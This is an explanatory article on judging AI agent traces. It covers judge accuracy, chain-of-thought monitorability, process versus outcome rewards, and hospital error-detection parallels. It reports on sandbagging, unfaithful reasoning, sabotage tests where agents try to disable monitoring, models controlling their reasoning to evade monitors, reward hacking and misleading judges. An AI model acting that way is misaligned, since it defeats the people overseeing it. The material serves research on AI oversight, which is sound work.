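Even the best judge missed more than half of the faulty steps in the coding traces, and it identified both the right step and the right category for only one error in ten. Sauron had done far better on planted faults, where it had a stated criterion to check. On TRAIL, it had to look for 21 kinds of error anywhere in the trace, with no end state to consult.

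These percentages measure only the share of annotated errors that a judge found, so a judge could raise them by naming more steps. They are also averages over traces, only 31 of which involve coding. That may be why a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found 57% of the faulty coding steps when it replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron, although it did slightly worse at identifying both the step and the error category.

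A judge can also locate an error but explain it incorrectly. In the reviews by Pisupati and colleagues, 844 flags pointed to a step that was wrong, but the reviewers rejected the explanation in 289 of them, about a third. A developer who trusted those explanations would examine the faulty step but try to fix the wrong problem. When several agents share the work, the judge must also determine which of them was at fault, a problem that Lù and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues (2025) with studying.

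### What human reviewers miss

These experiments usually treat human judgments as the correct answers, but people also disagree and overlook things. Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to judge the 106 web runs in their second set, usually two to a run. Each annotator first saw the task, the criteria and the trace. Two annotators agreed in 79.6% of runs on whether the agent had achieved the goal (kappa 0.57) and in 72.8% on whether it had worked well (kappa 0.45). People evidently find it harder to agree on the quality of the steps than on the result.

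The annotators then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise their own verdicts. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator said they had given too much credit to runs that looked methodical. One agent, asked for a list of neighbourhood maps, found the right page and extracted the names but never gave the user the list. Another applied all the right filters for a used Porsche but chose one that wasn't the cheapest. In a third case, the annotator had accepted a claim about a parcel shop's services because it sounded likely, though no screenshot confirmed it.

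These examples suggest that the verifier drew attention to real mistakes, but some annotators may have just deferred to it. Rosset and colleagues did not test how easily people abandon a correct judgement when shown a wrong verdict with plausible reasons.

The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with one another also depends on when the annotators gave their labels. On this set, the claim rests on a kappa of 0.58 against labels they gave after seeing the verifier's output. Against their earlier, independent labels, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. The verifier marked 62% of the runs that people had at first considered successful as failures. Those early labels were too lenient if the annotators were right to change their minds, but if they were deferring to the verifier, it is stricter than people are.

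Careful reading also takes a lot of time. The company that checked the AgentHorizon recordings spent 212.5 hours on one pass over the 850 failures, or 15 minutes each, and that was the shortest of its three rounds of review. All three took about 2,680 hours, more than three hours per recording, although the average recording lasts about 12 minutes. The reviewers spent some of that time on repeated passes while they settled their standards.

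People can review a trace faster when a model has already flagged errors in it. The reviewers in *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a coding run when they only had to assess errors that a model judge had marked. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating a SWE-bench run from scratch, though those runs are probably harder. GPT-5.5, using tools, judged an AgentHorizon recording for about 40 cents.

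## Should a judge also read the agent's written reasoning?

A judge can read all the actions in a trace and still not know why the agent took them. The agent's written reasoning may explain why, but the log proves only that the agent wrote it, not that it is true. If the refund agent writes "the order is eligible" without calling the eligibility tool, the judge has no evidence for that claim.

### What reasoning adds to the actions

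OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain steps, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages in reply. A judge who saw only these actions might conclude that Astra had mistaken an automated message for consent, but in some runs its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

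Intent also matters when an agent does badly on a test. It may lack the skill, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its actions can look the same either way. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive acts are obvious from the actions alone, so the reasoning is most useful for detecting subtler misconduct.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much it helps in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In their tests, an agent carries out a task and a second model, called a monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. The question may be whether a hint in the prompt influenced the agent's answer, which steps it used to solve a mathematical problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor reads the reasoning, the actions or both. "Actions" here include tool results and the final output. The score combines the monitor's success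 on positive and negative cases:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

A judge with a recall of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 would score 0.68. A coin flip would score 0.25, and a judge that flags everything would score zero.

Monitors that read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions. Longer reasoning generally made detection easier. In September 2026, OpenAI saw the same pattern when it ran the tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

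*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that detection from actions alone was much weaker. A looped model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before writing anything. In several examples with more loops, the model's final answer became shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had led to the answer, while the reasoning still did. But in question-answering tests like these, the "action" is little more than the answer. An agent that makes 50 tool calls gives an action-only judge far more evidence.

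A sabotage test at OpenAI produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI told the agent to do a real coding task and also a harmful one, such as disabling a monitoring system, without the monitors noticing. Monitors that saw the actions detected the sabotage far more often than monitors that read only the reasoning. Agents almost never evaded a monitor that read both. OpenAI designed that monitor to miss as little as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would be practical in ordinary use.

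The two results are compatible. Sabotage has to change something in the environment, so it leaves evidence in the actions. But a hint may influence an answer without leaving any evidence outside the reasoning.

### When the reasoning omits the real cause

Reasoning text is called faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. A model's internal steps are hard to observe, so researchers look for cases where the text must be leaving something out.

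In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible argument that omits what changed its answer.

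*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Because of these omissions, a judge should treat an incriminating passage very differently from a clean text. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain deliberate misconduct. The reasoning reveals it in 25% of those 20 and wrongly looks incriminating in 1% of the other 80.

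| What the judge finds in the reasoning | Faulty runs | Clean runs | Chance that the run is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incriminating passage | 5 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Nothing suspicious | 15 | 79.2 | 16% |

If the probability of misconduct starts at 20%, an incriminating passage in the agent's written reasoning raises it to 86%, but finding no such passage lowers it only to 16%, so a judge learns almost nothing from reasoning that looks clean.

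Written reasoning with no sign of wrongdoing should reassure a judge more when the agent would have needed to write out its reasoning to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring requires the text to contain the incriminating part of the reasoning, in a form the monitor can read, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning. A complicated sabotage plan might require the agent to write its reasoning down. Skipping an eligibility check takes no planning, so a judge should take very little reassurance from the refund agent not mentioning it.

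Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pointed out that existing evaluations didn't separate models that need to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to. They also noted that most used simple question answering.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three other ways written reasoning can fail. It can justify an answer the model has already settled on, help the model calculate without describing the calculation, or carry a hidden meaning in ordinary-looking words. Researchers need a different test for each, so a good score on hints alone doesn't establish that a model's reasoning is faithful.

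### A less informative model

The evidence on current models is less favourable than it was in 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card breaks the results down by what the monitor could read.

| What the monitor reads | Detection on Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
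|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows for long reasoning |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap largely closed on some tests but remained on others. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the patient.

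The gain from actions alone is less encouraging than it looks. Astra's final answers acknowledged hints more often than Sol's on two of the tests. But on another, Astra scored better only because it hid a breach of confidentiality more clumsily than Sol did. Some of the remaining difference came from monitors misjudging Sol.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves monitors with only its actions, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated the lack of such control as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. OpenAI measures control by giving models harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%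 of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

A model's ability to control its reasoning isn't evidence that it uses that ability to deceive. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task in unrelated text. For simpler misconduct, though, a judge has less reason to be reassured by clean reasoning from Astra than from Sol.

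Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning, although it considers the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked.

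Outside evaluators often can't make the comparison themselves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days but had never had access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each mentioned being tested. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw text.

### When the judge believes the agent

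*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines what an ideal judge gains from reading the reasoning as

uplift = accuracy with the prompt and the reasoning − accuracy with the prompt alone

By Blackwell's theorem, a judge that makes the best use of its information can't do worse on average by also reading the agent's reasoning, but a real judge has no such guarantee. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges wrongly passed failed runs far more often when researchers altered the reasoning text and left the actions unchanged.

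One response is to judge the actions first and then read the reasoning. In the refund run, the judge would first check that the trace contains no eligibility result, then read the reasoning to find out why. If the judge started with the agent's reasoning, "the order is recent, so I can pay directly", it might accept the excuse before noticing that the result was missing. METR's analysts showed a similar weakness when they adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating.

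The case for this order is based on how the two records are made, not on an experiment comparing different orders. A judge should still read the reasoning when the actions look clean, because the agent may have mentioned a fault there that the judge hadn't thought to look for, or an intention it never acted on.

A judge can also check each claim in the reasoning against the tool results, as FaithDetector does with agents' final reports. *Gaming the Judge* recommends judges that verify claims against observable evidence. In its experiments, simply telling judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced their errors but didn't eliminate them, and making judges harder to mislead often made them worse at recognising successful runs.

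A judge can use tool results to verify the agent's statements about the environment, such as "the tool approved the refund", but not its statements about its motives. If the agent writes that it skipped a check because it believed the order was recent, the tool results can show whether the order was recent but not whether that belief was why it skipped the check.

OpenAI monitors its own agents with a model that reviews their recent reasoning and tool use together, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events from the available transcripts and can run code to examine the evidence, so the reasoning can prompt an investigation without deciding its outcome.

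### What training does to the reasoning

Both methods protect the judge from misleading reasoning. Developers also have to be careful about training an agent against a judge that reads its reasoning, because this can make the reasoning less informative, as Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 state that automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Monitors that don't affect the reward may still read it. A drawback is that a grader may reward a run in which the agent cheated if only the reasoning reveals the cheating.

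Companies have found the rule hard to follow. OpenAI built a system to search for violations and discovered that graders had access to the reasoning in parts of the training of several of its models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar lapses at Anthropic. One technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it.

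OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' results on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence that exposing the reasoning to the graders did little harm.

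The tests could still miss a narrow change. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs and receives a lower mark each time. Training might teach it to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of runs, so only about 15 runs in a million would include such an admission and be marked down for it. Average scores would barely change if the admissions disappeared, but developers would lose the evidence they most need. Redwood tentatively put the probability that training had suppressed such admissions at 3%.

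Even perfect separation might not preserve the reasoning. Redwood notes that rewards for outputs can also change how a model reasons, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit the earlier model's habits. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

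Some researchers therefore want to train models to reason informatively, as well as avoid pressure that makes their reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that encourages the written reasoning to retain distinctions relevant to the model's output, without specifying what a future monitor will look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where the researchers had deliberately degraded it. Those models had a known defect, but a developer of an ordinary model would first have to find out what its reasoning had stopped disclosing.

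## Does training on steps work better than training on results?

A developer who hides an agent's reasoning from the judge during training, as OpenAI's guidelines require, still has to decide separately what the judge reads and what it scores. For example, a judge can read the full trace and return one score for the run, and a program that checks only results can produce a score for every step.

| | One score for the run | A score for each step |
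|---|---|---|
| Checks only results | Was the refund correct? | After each step, let the agent finish the run many times and count how often the refund is correct |
| Reads the trace | Was the refund correct, and did the agent follow the procedure? | Was this step correct? |

Papers describe both methods in the right-hand column as process feedback, but the two methods score a skipped eligibility check differently. The refund in that run is correct every time, so a step score calculated from later results gives the omission full marks. A judge that reads the trace can penalise the omission, even with a single score for the whole run. The judge's input therefore determines which faults training can discourage. Step scores mainly help the agent learn which step led to the penalty.

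### Finding the wrong step

Consider a run of ten steps that fails because step 7 is wrong.

| Feedback | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A score for each step on its own merits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step scores up to the first mistake | 1 | 0 | none |

Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps deserve credit or blame. If a ten-step run fails because of a mistake in step 7, training on a single score for the result makes all ten steps less likely, including the nine sound ones. The unfair penalty on sound steps averages out over many runs, because they also appear in successes while the mistake appears only in failures, but this can take a long time.

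*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argues that most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one has failed provides little information. Suppose a run has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, about 35% of runs succeed, and seeing one fail lowers the probability that a given step was right from 90% to 85%. If the agent gets each step right half the time, one run in 1,024 succeeds, and a failure lowers that probability only from 50% to 49.95%.

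Success is easier to interpret than failure. If every mistake ruins the result, all ten steps in a successful run must be sound. But when a mistake doesn't show in the result, the agent gets credit for it too.

### Two experiments in mathematics

Early evidence on the two kinds of feedback came from school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model to solve short word problems in written steps. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correct answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

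The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers selected one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, which is trained to predict how good a solution is.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
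| Reward for correct answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward from a model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from a model trained on step labels | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

A model rewarded for correct answers got nearly the same share of final answers wrong as one trained to imitate complete human solutions, but its reasoning was faulty much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It reached the correct answer, 12, partly by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

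The reasoning error rates are rough estimates, because each comes from 200 correct solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough. The comparison also involves more than the choice of feedback. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process feedback because the model learns from every step of the human solution.

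In their most surprising result, the predictions of the reward model trained only on final answers matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for it than working out the answer. Training the solver against this reward model, instead of directly on correct answers, lowered reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

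They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. By contrast, training a reward model on correct refunds would not teach it to reward the eligibility check.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more step labels and used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Their best reward model, trained on step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts to choose from for each question, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

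Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used their large reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of feedback:

| What produced the feedback | What the small model received |
|---|---|
| A check of the final answer | One verdict per solution |
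| The large model, after reading every step | One verdict per solution |
| The large model, after reading every step | A verdict on each step up to the first mistake |

This separates the two choices described at the start of the section and shows that seeing more of the solution and locating the mistake each helped. Training on one verdict from a judge that had read every step worked noticeably better than training on a check of the final answer, because the judge could reject correct answers with faulty reasoning. Training on the same judge's verdicts on each step worked better still, at every amount of data tested.

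Lightman and colleagues' results with step labels seem to contradict Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding that step and outcome feedback lead to similar final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since in their own data a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback. They had step labels for 75,000 solutions, while Uesato and colleagues had them for 1,560.

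But the OpenAI team used its reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training gives a model many more chances to find the reward model's mistakes, and this became the main reason for turning away from step rewards.

### Why DeepSeek returned to results

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason well from rewards for results. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards from fixed rules. A program checked whether the final answer matched the correct one or the code ran correctly, and whether the model had used the required format. The full model, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

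DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons for giving up: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also invites reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the scoring model's mistakes. Developers also have to keep retraining the scoring model.

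This was a failed early attempt rather than a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how well step rewards could have worked. DeepSeek's first two reasons also apply less to some agents than to free-form reasoning, because a tool call has a clear beginning and end, and a written procedure may specify what must come before it.

The objection about reward hacking also applies to training on results when a model judges them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that any reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. A step reward doesn't need a model if a program can check the step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes checks derived from the declared inputs and outputs of each operation. Rules like those in Mohammadi's program could supply such rewards at the refund desk, but it would be hard to write a rule that checks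 whether the agent asked the customer a sensible question.

### Can an agent recover step scores from results?

Step scores may add less information to final scores than they seem to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined whether a program could reconstruct step scores from final scores. If a run with steps A and B scores 2 and a run with steps A and C scores 1, step B must be worth one point more than step C. With enough overlapping runs, the program can find values for all the steps that add up to the observed totals, then train the agent as if a judge had scored each step.

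They prove that the resulting error in estimating how well an agent performs is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded runs, |R| the number of reward rules under consideration and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the recorded runs cover the new agent's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes a certain step in a certain situation and how often the recorded runs contain that step.

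The advance is in using C, which compares the agents one step at a time, so the recorded data need not include whole runs like the new agent's. Suppose the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten particular steps, and its earlier choices don't affect the situations it meets. That whole run is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely, but C is only 2. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from results is no harder statistically than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of H, the number of steps in a run. Those factors can be large. To keep the bound the same for runs of 100 steps instead of 10, a developer would need 1,000 times as many runs, although such a bound may overstate how many are needed in practice.

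The proof assumes that the final score is the sum of the true step rewards. If skipping the eligibility check is harmful, scoring only the refund amount violates this assumption because the score leaves out that harm, and more data wouldn't fix this.

It also assumes that the recorded runs already contain the useful steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to discover those steps by trial and error. It gives a method that learns efficiently from final scores in a broad class of problems, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from final scores alone takes far more runs. The number of runs required grows with the square of d, the number of features that determine the reward, when each step is scored, but it grows exponentially with d when only the final result is scored, so doubling d roughly squares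 the number of runs. This is a worst case built for a proof, and it doesn't show how often real agents face such problems.

When developers can restart a run from any point, they often estimate a step's value by how often the agent succeeds after it. Jia and colleagues show that developers should reward each step for how much it changes this success rate, because rewarding the success rate itself can train the agent to take the wrong route.

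For example, an agent currently chooses between route A and route B with equal probability. On route A, it then picks at random between an option that always works and one that never does, so it succeeds 50% of the time. On route B, it succeeds 90% of the time whatever it picks. Before it chooses a route, its success rate is therefore 70%.

| Route | Chance of success | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
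|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the option that works | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then either option | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of success rates across its steps chooses route B, although it could succeed every time on route A. Adding up the changes in success rate from step to step instead always favours the better route, because the total equals the final chance of success minus the starting one.

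### A test with search agents

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback on steps with feedback on results for a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Many of the questions, such as which of two films had the director who died later, require several searches. At each step, the agent writes a query, extracts evidence or gives an answer.

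To get step feedback, the researchers had GPT-4o explore many ways of answering each question. They defined the value of an unfinished run as

value = average of (correctness of the final answer × α^(number of steps))

over its possible continuations, where α is at most 1 and penalises long routes. Finishing every continuation would have taken too long, so a language model that knew the right answer estimated the value of each new step. The researchers then trained the agent to prefer the better of two possible next steps, using 13,289 such pairs from 4,603 questions.

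| Training | Questions used | Exactly correct answers, average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | about 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | about 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Reward for the final answer | about 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Preferences between steps | about 5,000 | 34.5% |

With the same questions, the agent trained on step feedback scored 13.2 percentage points higher than the one trained on outcome feedback. But outcome feedback had not improved the agent at all, and doubling the questions reduced the gap to 2.5 points. An existing agent, Search-R1, had learned from the final answers to 90,000 questions and scored 32.8%. Step feedback's main advantage here was that it needed fewer questions.

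The experiment doesn't show that step feedback caused all of that advantage. The preferred steps came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, while the agent rewarded for answers learned from its own attempts. The training algorithms also differed. Copying GPT-4o's preferred steps barely helped, so access to good examples is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. However, the agent trained with step feedback also learned from GPT-4o's worse steps, which imitation left out.

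Two of the published examples show a weakness in the step judge. In one, the agent's first query asks only about the first film, and the judge scores the unfinished run 15, calling the reasoning "severely incomplete". In the other, the agent starts with the same query, finds the same evidence, continues to the correct answer and scores 88. The judge had penalised a sound opening for being unfinished. Zhang and colleagues compare alternative next steps from the same point, so a low score does no harm if the alternatives score low too. But penalising unfinished work could still steer the agent towards cramming everything into one query.

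### What step feedback costs

Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human-written text per question to reward final answers, and hundreds to provide complete solutions. They discarded about 20% of their step labels because the raters disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels and used about 800,000. Their labellers had to pass a test on 30 problems, and stopped reviewing each solution at its first mistake, so labelling steps took about as much work as judging the whole solution. They mainly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly. From experiments with small models, they estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions.

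Developers can avoid human labels in several ways. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a judge of proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct. Developers therefore estimate this from later results, which requires more computation. For example, completing a ten-step run eight times from the end of every step takes 360 additional steps. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would also need a simulated environment that the developer can restore to its state after each step.

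### When the judge's mistakes become the reward

A judge that is accurate before training can become unreliable during it. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs use a trick that the judge always rewards, such as announcing a refund that the agent never made, and the judge rewards half of the other runs. A test on these original runs would find the mistake in only one case in a hundred. But if each round of training scales the share of each kind of run in proportion to its average reward, the odds that a run uses the trick double every round. After ten rounds, 91% of runs use it.

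Human judges are vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check answers to reading questions and programming problems within a time limit. After training on human feedback, the models' answers won more approval without being correct more often, and people accepted wrong answers more often. Those models are now old, but Lang and colleagues described the same incentive when evaluators see only part of a run.

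An agent can trick a judge especially easily in some ways when the judge reads only the answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models gave an agent's plausible answer scores of at least 0.85. The trace showed that the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended, and a program that checked the trace gave it 0.000. If a developer used the two models' scores as rewards, the agent would learn that it could skip the retrieval.

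Flynt's program combines a score for the answer with one for how the agent reached it. In one type of question, the agent has to establish that something never happened, for instance that nobody wrote a report on an incident. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%, so an agent that correctly answers "no" without searching scores 0.30. Someone first has to specify where the agent should look and which documents it may use. Flynt used the program only for evaluation. If it were used for training, an agent might learn to open the required documents without using them.

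Step scores give an agent more ways to raise its score without doing better work. If each sound step is worth one point and the developer adds the points up, a ten-step run scores 10, and the same run with five redundant lookups scores 15. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If the judge is 95% sure of every step, ten steps score 0.60 and fifteen score 0.46, which removes the reward for padding but favours short runs. A skipped eligibility check isn't a step, so it gets no score. Unless the judge marks down the payment that follows, skipping the check raises the multiplied score.

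An agent can also influence the criteria it is judged by. Rosset and colleagues found that when a judge model wrote and applied its criteria in a single call, it tailored them to what the agent had done. They now have the judge write the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. This separation matters more in training than in evaluation, because the agent would otherwise be rewarded for behaving in ways that lead the judge to write easy criteria.

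Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Checking the refund amount is reliable but incomplete, because an agent can pay the right amount without checking eligibility. A developer could reward the correct refund and have a program penalise any payment made without a passed eligibility check, so neither would need a learned judge.

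### Approving steps before their results are known

Some tricks take several steps to set up, and an agent learns them only because a later reward makes the earlier steps more likely. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rated each action separately, the assistant could still influence them, but the higher ratings that followed would not reinforce its earlier actions.

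MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, develops this idea. Training is short-sighted because each step earns only its own immediate reward. The overseer, a person or a model, looks ahead and approves steps that seem likely to be useful later.

In one of the researchers' tests, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward if it passes. Ordinary training can teach the model to write trivial tests. With invented numbers, the incentive looks like this:

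| First step | Chance that the program passes | Overseer's approval of the tests | Reward for this step in ordinary training | Reward for this step in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In MONA, the reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them, so the model gains nothing by making them easy. The overseer only needs to prefer thorough tests, even if it doesn't recognise the whole scheme. Step scores calculated from later results would still favour trivial tests, just as ordinary training does, because every program passes them.

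The drawback is that the agent can learn only long-term strategies whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful. If an unusual first step would lead to an excellent result but looks pointless to the overseer, MONA discourages it, whereas an agent in ordinary training could learn that it is valuable. Uesato and colleagues give computer chip layout as an example of the general problem. A developer can reward a layout for using little power and space without knowing how to design one, but approving each design decision would require detailed expertise.

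The agent can exploit the overseer's approval within a single step, for example by writing tests that look thorough but check very little. MONA removes the incentive to set up such a deception over several steps, but the developer still needs an overseer who can tell good tests from bad ones.

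## What have other fields found when they compared observation with reports?

Hospitals, employers and social scientists were checking people's accounts of their work against other records long before AI agents existed. Their most useful studies measured the same events in at least two ways, so any difference between the figures must come from the methods. The people in these studies forget, worry about their reputations and behave differently when someone is watching. Some, but not all, of these tendencies have counterparts in AI agents.

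### Harm to hospital patients

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of detecting harm in 795 admissions to three American hospitals. They counted as harm any unintended physical injury from medical care that led to death or required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital.

One method relied on staff to report such events voluntarily. Another, the Patient Safety Indicators, used a program to search the codes that hospitals assign to each patient at discharge. The last was the Global Trigger Tool, in which reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search patients' records for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove harm, but it shows the reviewers where to investigate. A doctor then checks what they find.

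At one hospital, a separate team read everything available on the same patients, including their other health and financial records. Classen and colleagues used that team's findings to calculate how well each method identified harmed patients. At this hospital, they also tested a program that searches a wider range of codes.

| Method | Harms found, of 393 | Most severe harms found, of 33 | Recall at one hospital | False alarm rate at one hospital | Youden's J |
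|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record review with triggers | 354 | 26 | 94.9% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5 | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Wider search of codes | not tested | not tested | 46.6% | 9.9% | 0.37 |
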